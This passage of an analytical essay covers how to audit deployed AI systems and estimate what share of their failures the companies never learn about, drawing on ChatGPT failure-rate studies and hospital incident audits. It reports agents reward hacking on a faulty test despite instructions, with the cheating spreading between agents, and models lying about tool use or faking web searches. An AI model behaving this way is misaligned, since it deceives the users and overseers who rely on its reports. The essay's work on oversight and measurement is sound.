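Duplicate reports cause the opposite error. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) notes that a vehicle's manufacturer, its software supplier and its operator may all have to report the same crash to the US regulator. If an AI company files 1,000 reports about 800 different failures and misses another 1,000 failures, p is 0.44, but counting every report as a separate failure would give 0.50.

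Engineers may prefer to count faults, since those are what they fix, but a random sample of interactions over-represents faults that caused many failures. A 1% sample will almost certainly include a fault that caused 5,000 failures, but has only a 1% chance of including one that caused only one. To correct for this, the analyst gives each sampled failure a weight of 1/(fb), where f is the sampling rate and b is the number of failures its fault caused. The weights for each fault then add up to 1 on average.

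The detection rate is much higher when counted by fault rather than by individual failure. If each affected user has an independent 2% chance of complaining, a fault that affects 100 users has an 87% chance of drawing at least one complaint. The company could therefore learn of most of its large faults while receiving reports of only 2% of its failures.

### Auditing whole conversations

Reviewers often need to read a whole conversation to judge one turn, so a company may prefer to sample whole conversations and label every turn. Failures tend to cluster within conversations, so extra turns from the same conversation are less informative than turns from different ones.

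Let b be the number of turns in each conversation and ρ the correlation between any two of them. If each turn's label has variance σ², the sum of b labels has variance bσ² + b(b − 1)ρσ². Independent turns would give bσ². The ratio is the design effect:

1 + (b − 1)ρ

With b = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large and the standard error 2.3 times as large. One million turns drawn this way give about as much precision as 182,000 turns drawn singly. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that another turn in a conversation fails, given that one has, so ρ = 0.5 means that about half of the other turns in that conversation also fail.

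Sampling whole conversations can still be worthwhile. Ten turns from one conversation carry as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, separately sampled turns, so reviewing the conversation is more efficient if it takes less than 1.8 times as much work as judging one turn in context. The company could also define the whole conversation as the interaction. This removes the problem, but λ then refers to failed conversations, and reports must also be counted by conversation.

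### Past traffic and future bursts

Clustering does little harm when the company samples single interactions at random and only wants to describe past traffic. If it samples 1% of turns, the sample will include an average of only 0.09 other turns from the same conversation for each sampled turn in a ten-turn conversation. The sampling error depends on how many failures occurred that month, regardless of how they were grouped. If there were 5,000 failures, a 1% sample will contain about 50 of them, give or take 7, whether they came from one fault or 5,000.

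The number of failures next month is harder to predict. If last month's 2,000 failures all arose separately, the monthly number would typically fluctuate by about 45. If they came from four faults that each spoiled 500 interactions, and the number of faults follows a Poisson distribution, it would typically fluctuate by two faults, or 1,000 failures. That is three times the standard error of the audit in the running example. Even a perfect count of last month's failures would not reduce this fluctuation. The company has to observe more months to learn how often such faults occur.

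*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides experimental evidence that agents' failures cluster. The agents were told not to cheat and worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. In the main model tested, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents in teams once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

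Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated anyway.

These numbers don't give ρ for a deployed service. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. But a company that runs large teams of agents shouldn't assume the agents' failures are independent. If it audited every run in a team of 256, even a correlation of 0.1 would make the variance 26.5 times what it would be with independent failures.

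### Waiting for late reports

Some users report a failure weeks later, for instance when faulty code breaks. If staff match the audit's failures to reports too early, they will count some failures as unreported because the reports haven't arrived yet. Suppose 60% of reports arrive within a week of the interaction and the rest within 60 days. Then, of the 20 failures in the running example's audit, 6 would have reports after a week and 10 after 60 days.

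| When staff count the reports | Reported | Missed (estimate) | Total | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after 60 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| Everything after one week | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 0.30 |
| Month's reports after 60 days, audit matches after one week | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 | 0.42 |

Both consistent rules give the right total, but they give different values of p because a company learns of fewer failures in a week than in two months. The company should therefore fix a waiting period in advance, measure it from each interaction rather than from the end of the month, and state it with the estimate. A short wait also misses more reports of the types of failure that people notice slowly, just as New Yorkers take months to report root and pavement problems.

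Reviewers who find a severe failure should escalate it immediately instead of waiting 60 days. Staff should label the escalation as coming from the audit so that it doesn't count as a report.

The audit's findings can also leak into the report count indirectly. Suppose engineers retrain the classifier on the audit's findings and rerun it on the month's traffic. If it now flags four of the ten missed failures it was trained on, but no others, the company would estimate 600 missed failures and a p of 0.63. The company can prevent this by counting only flags from the classifier version running at the time of the interaction.

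### When an estimate expires

An estimate of p describes one combination of model, users, classifier and reporting interface. Suppose an audit in January finds p = 0.5, and in March a better complaint button raises it to 0.8. With 2,000 failures a month throughout, reports rise from 1,000 to 1,600. A company still using January's p would estimate 3,200 failures and might withdraw a model that hadn't changed. It would be more dangerous if a new model failed twice as often but less noticeably, so that p fell from 0.5 to 0.25. Reports would stay at 1,000 a month, and the failure rate would seem unchanged.

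HHS OIG's earlier hospital audit, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that these systems captured 14% of harm events. In the later audit, the share was between 35% and 51%, depending on how one counts the 16% of events whose status was unclear. Some of the increase may be real, but the later audit also counted other surveillance systems.

Detection can also change for one type of failure while the overall figures stay flat. *Multifaceted interventions for improving spontaneous reporting of adverse drug reactions* describes a Chinese hospital that encouraged staff to report serious reactions. The reporting rate for serious reactions rose about sevenfold, while the rate for all reactions hardly changed. The paper attributes the rise to the campaign, although without an audit it can't exclude a real increase in serious reactions. Changes in the law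 can also affect which reactions get reported. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, growth in the European database after new rules in 2012 seems to have come mainly from non-serious reactions reported by people outside the health professions.

Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with potential for distorting users' beliefs, judgments or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the conversations had changed or different people were giving ratings. They suggest that better models may make fewer basic mistakes, so complaints about those mistakes no longer dominate the feedback.

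The share of failures that get detected might change less than the failure rate. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer old user requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most failures were still invisible. This is only weak evidence that detection is stable, because the test used single exchanges, which give the user no chance to object in a later message.

### One large audit or many small ones

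If the company can do 2.5 million reviews a year, it could do them all in January or review about 208,000 interactions every month. If it misses 1,000 failures a month, the January audit would find about 25 of them and estimate p for January fairly precisely. A monthly audit would find about two, far too few for a useful monthly estimate. Over the year, the monthly audits would also find about 25, but these would come from twelve months of faults and bursts instead of one.

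The small audits can also reveal a large change. Suppose missed failures rise in July from 1,000 to 4,000 a month while reports stay the same, so the expected number found in each small audit rises from 2 to 8. If the company investigates whenever reviewers find six or more, it has an 84% chance of noticing the rise in the first month. When nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm in about 2% of months, so roughly one year in five would include one. A company that relied on its January audit would not notice the rise until the following January.

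Small audits are poor at detecting modest changes, and a twelve-month running average mixes old conditions with new ones. After a major release, the analyst should start a new count instead of adding to the old one. The company can also reserve part of the budget for a larger audit after a release or an alarm. If the missed rate has quadrupled, that audit needs only about 625,000 reviews to find 25 missed failures.

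## What audits of deployed AI systems have measured

Some companies now publish how often something goes wrong in their live traffic, but none appears to have published what share of those failures it already knew about. Outsiders can therefore estimate the failure rate, λ, for some AI systems, but not the share already known, p. Hospital researchers have measured both, and their results give an idea of how much a reporting system can miss.

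### Failure rates in ChatGPT

The most detailed figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. The study covers 20 kinds of failure in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

The main purpose of OpenAI's study was forecasting. Before a release, the researchers take recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the replies for each kind of failure. After the release, the researchers grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way. This last step resembles an audit because it estimates λ from live traffic rather than from flags or complaints.

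The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized the forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at its actual failure rates.

| Failure | Previous model | Forecast | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about the use or results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
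| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help or praise for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The running example's rate of 1 in 50,000 would be 2 in this table, so most of these failures are far more common. The forecast correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect simulation no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

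The simulation was not clearly better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, the simulation had the smaller error in 8.

An error like the one for calculator hacking would badly distort an estimate of p. Suppose flags and complaints had identified one case per 100,000 replies. OpenAI would have concluded that it caught 59% of cases if it used the forecast rate (1/1.7), but only 3% if it used the measured rate (1/35.2).

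For the typical category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during this period, so the researchers can't attribute the variation to users alone. Whatever the cause, an audit may not stay valid until the next release.

All these rates depend on the grader. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but the published rates are the graders' raw results. Even a very small error rate would matter for the rarest categories. If the grader wrongly failed 1 in 100,000 acceptable replies, those mistakes would account for more than a quarter of the measured rate for self-harm.

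### Traffic and failures outside the sample

The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes OpenAI employees, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, as well as traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's API. The rates therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most use of agents that can delete files or send emails falls in the excluded traffic, where a single failure can do more damage.

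The researchers also looked for kinds of failure that weren't on their list. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, they set their detection threshold at 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A failure that common would occur 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They chose 0.5% so that, even with ten new kinds of failure, the chance of any of them occurring fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

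A new kind of failure at the running example's rate of 1 in 50,000 would be below this threshold. It would occur 14 times on average, with an 11% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. There is also little evidence that the search would find every kind of failure with at least ten cases. In a retrospective test, the automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that test covered only one, fairly common behaviour.

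The researchers acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one case would be about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which is the stratified design described earlier. They add that this wouldn't help with failures that arise from a model's new abilities if old conversations don't trigger them.

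### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can have a model reply to conversations that are already public. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this approach with WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic.

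About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Because the rates span four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to decide whether a model's failure rate exceeds a limit of 1 in 20,000. In the main study, which used three of the models, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models failed less often in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

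The estimates were worst for failures connected with tools and agents. In the six such categories that Sheahan and Carroll counted, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. Grading without the model's written reasoning, as outsiders usually must, made less difference, raising the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

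Outsiders can use the same conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies this way, using 10,000 conversations and GPT-5.4 as the judge. They warn that the judge may favour OpenAI's models, and they had no live failure rates for the other companies' models.

But estimating p requires matching replies to user reports, and only replies from live traffic can have such reports. Even a perfect WildChat study couldn't estimate p, because its new replies never reached a user. The same is true of OpenAI's forecasts.

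### The missing column

OpenAI's measurements after release use live replies. To allow p to be estimated from them, OpenAI would only need to publish how many failures in each row had already led to a flag, complaint or escalation. The next table adds a column for this number, filled with invented values. The failure counts assume that the published rates come from about 700,000 replies.

| Failure | Measured rate per 100,000 | Failures in the sample | Already reported (invented) | p | 95% interval for p |
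|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 1,448 | 29 | 2% | 1.4% to 2.9% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 246 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 26 | 18 | 69% | 50% to 84% |

From numbers like these, readers would learn that OpenAI found out about most of the dangerous self-harm replies and almost none of the lies about tools. OpenAI could use ordinary reports to estimate failure rates between audits. If it received 500 reports of unsafe self-harm replies the next month, it would estimate about 720 failures, with a range of roughly 600 to 1,000 from the uncertainty about p alone. If the company published its total reports for each category, readers could apply the combined estimator and narrow the intervals for p.

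As in any audit, failures that neither the grader nor the routine channels recognised would make p look too high.

Matching conversations to earlier reports doesn't require anyone to know who the user was. OpenAI removed account details from the conversations before analysing them. Before removing those details, it could add a yes-or-no field showing whether there was an earlier report.

### The nearest published figures

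Pinterest publishes a method for estimating λ, and OpenAI has compared its internal monitor with employees' reports, but neither company has published the share of randomly sampled failures that it had already caught.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for users in distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates include conversations in which the model may have responded well, so they aren't failure rates. OpenAI estimates that an update made responses that fall short of its guidelines 65–80% less common, but doesn't give their rate before or after the update. It notes in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of unsafe conversations, but doesn't state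 that share.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the missing figure. It examined Ash, a chatbot for mental health support made by the company that employs most of the researchers. Ash has a separate classifier that checks for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and shows users where to get help. A judge model read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and flagged 800. The classifier had already detected 456 of these. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 contained signs of risk the classifier had missed. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot itself had told the user where to get help, which left three failures.

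The psychologists didn't check the 456 conversations the classifier flagged, so the 85% detection rate these counts imply (456 of 536) assumes that all 456 were risky. In a separate step, clinicians who hadn't seen the classifier's or the judge's results read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000 and found six with signs of risk. That suggests about 200 in the full set, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 430, so many of the 456 were probably false alarms. If there were 200 and the classifier missed 80, it detected 60%. The interval allows detection rates from almost zero to about 81%.

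Even these figures may be too high, because the psychologists read only conversations the judge had flagged. In the September half of the data, they read a conversation if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. In the December half, the threshold was three runs, because the earlier rule had produced more false alarms than they could keep up with. Stamatis and colleagues report that the judge flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, but they don't report how many the classifier detected.

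A failure can also go unreported after an automatic check detects it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People reviewed 100 test conversations and confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. The automatic check that passes or fails each conversation had passed all 100. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge model behind the check noted suspected bugs in 125, but the final pass or fail result depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes didn't affect it.

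The conversations came from a test program rather than customers, so they don't show what share of failures in live orders goes unreported. They do suggest that when a failure has no report, an auditor could search the classifiers' raw outputs as well as the list of alerts. If the signal is in the raw outputs, the company can repair the connection between the classifiers and the alerts without building a better classifier.

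### How hospitals measured unreported harm

A 2012 report by HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, used patient records to count cases of harm in American hospitals. It started from a random sample of 780 patients, drawn from about a million who were discharged in October 2008 and covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and physicians then examined 420 cases in detail. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

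The investigators then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events (t), and their systems had captured 40 of them (x), or 14% (p = 0.14).

Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death. They had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Falls happen at a particular moment, and hospitals often train staff to report them. Administrators thought staff hadn't considered 62% of all the events reportable. None of the hospitals where investigators interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report.

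The true figure could be somewhat higher than 14%. Two years had passed between the events and the questions, and hospitals may have lost some reports or been reluctant to release them.

A year earlier, *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) had found an even lower share. Reviewers examined the records of 795 patients at three large hospitals with well-developed safety programmes. They looked for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote, and read further when they found one. They detected 354 harmful events, while an automated search of discharge codes detected 35 and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems detected 4. According to American Medical News (2011), the record review and the code search each detected four deaths, and the voluntary systems detected none.

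Voluntary reports detected 4 of the paper's 393 events, or 1%. The counts for the three methods (354, 35 and 4) add up to exactly 393, so either no event was found by more than one method, or the researchers credited each event to a single method. If they credited each event to a single method, staff could also have reported some of the 354, and 1% would be too low. A more thorough review at one of the hospitals supports a very low figure. The voluntary system there identified none of the harmed patients, while the trigger method identified 95%. An AI company can avoid the ambiguity by publishing how many failures appear in both the audit and the reports.

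Later estimates vary. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, found that voluntary reports detect about 4% of the events that trigger-based reviews do. HHS OIG's later audit, described earlier, found a much higher share, at least 35% (94 events). Its investigators traced events from HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), which had found that 25% of Medicare patients suffered harm during hospital stays in October 2018.

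Much of the gap comes from the other surveillance systems that the later audit included. Fierce Healthcare reports that medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. An AI company would also have to choose whether to count, for example, a fault that engineers noticed in the logs before anyone complained. Either rule can work, but a p of 0.14 under one can't be compared with a p of 0.35 under the other.

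Among 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

### What the law requires

Reporting laws usually apply to incidents that a company knows about. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. It also requires them to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use. Under the Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

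Neither law requires a company to estimate how many incidents it failed to discover. A company with poor detection will have fewer incidents to report, and a regulator who sees only the reports can't tell it apart from a company with a safer system.

Hospitals also don't always report events when the law requires it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured to outside authorities, but hospitals reported only 5 of those 15. If hospitals capture reportable events about as often as other harm, between 35% and 51% of the time, authorities learn of only about 12–17% of the events that hospitals must report. The sample is small, but the calculation shows that a regulator's chance of detecting a failure can be much lower than the company's.

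### Who could run an audit

To estimate p, an auditor needs a random sample of interactions and the reports to match them with, and few people outside the company have either.

| Auditor | Interactions it can read | Reports it can match | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Most, unless contracts or privacy choices forbid it | All its own | λ and p for the traffic it may read |
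| An outside auditor working with the company | A sample without identifying details | Those the company provides | λ and p, if the company's records are complete |
| A business that uses the model in its own product | Its own customers' | Its own complaints and any alerts the provider shares | λ and p for its own product |
| An independent researcher | Public or donated conversations | Usually none | A rough λ |

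All of these audits are limited by traffic that nobody is allowed to read. Suppose a company can review 60% of its interactions and misses 1 failure per 100,000 of them. If it misses 5 per 100,000 in the other 40%, its overall missed rate is 2.6 per 100,000, and further review of the readable traffic won't reveal this. The company could ask a random sample of the excluded customers for permission, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could also let a business customer run the audit itself and share only the counts.

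Reviewing conversations also exposes private material. OpenAI limited this by having models do the grading and publishing only aggregate rates. The Ash study removed identifying details before psychologists read anything, and the researchers haven't released the transcripts. A company could limit human review to the interactions that a judge model flags, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the judge misses.

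An outside auditor also has to trust the list the sample comes from. HHS OIG could choose patients from Medicare's records of hospital stays, so the hospitals had no say in which cases it examined. No regulator holds a comparable list of AI conversations. The company could give the auditor a fixed list of anonymous interaction numbers, with the reports already attached, before the auditor draws the sample. The company could then no longer remove awkward cases or add reports after learning which interactions the auditor had picked. The auditor would still need to check that the list was complete, for example against billing or server records.
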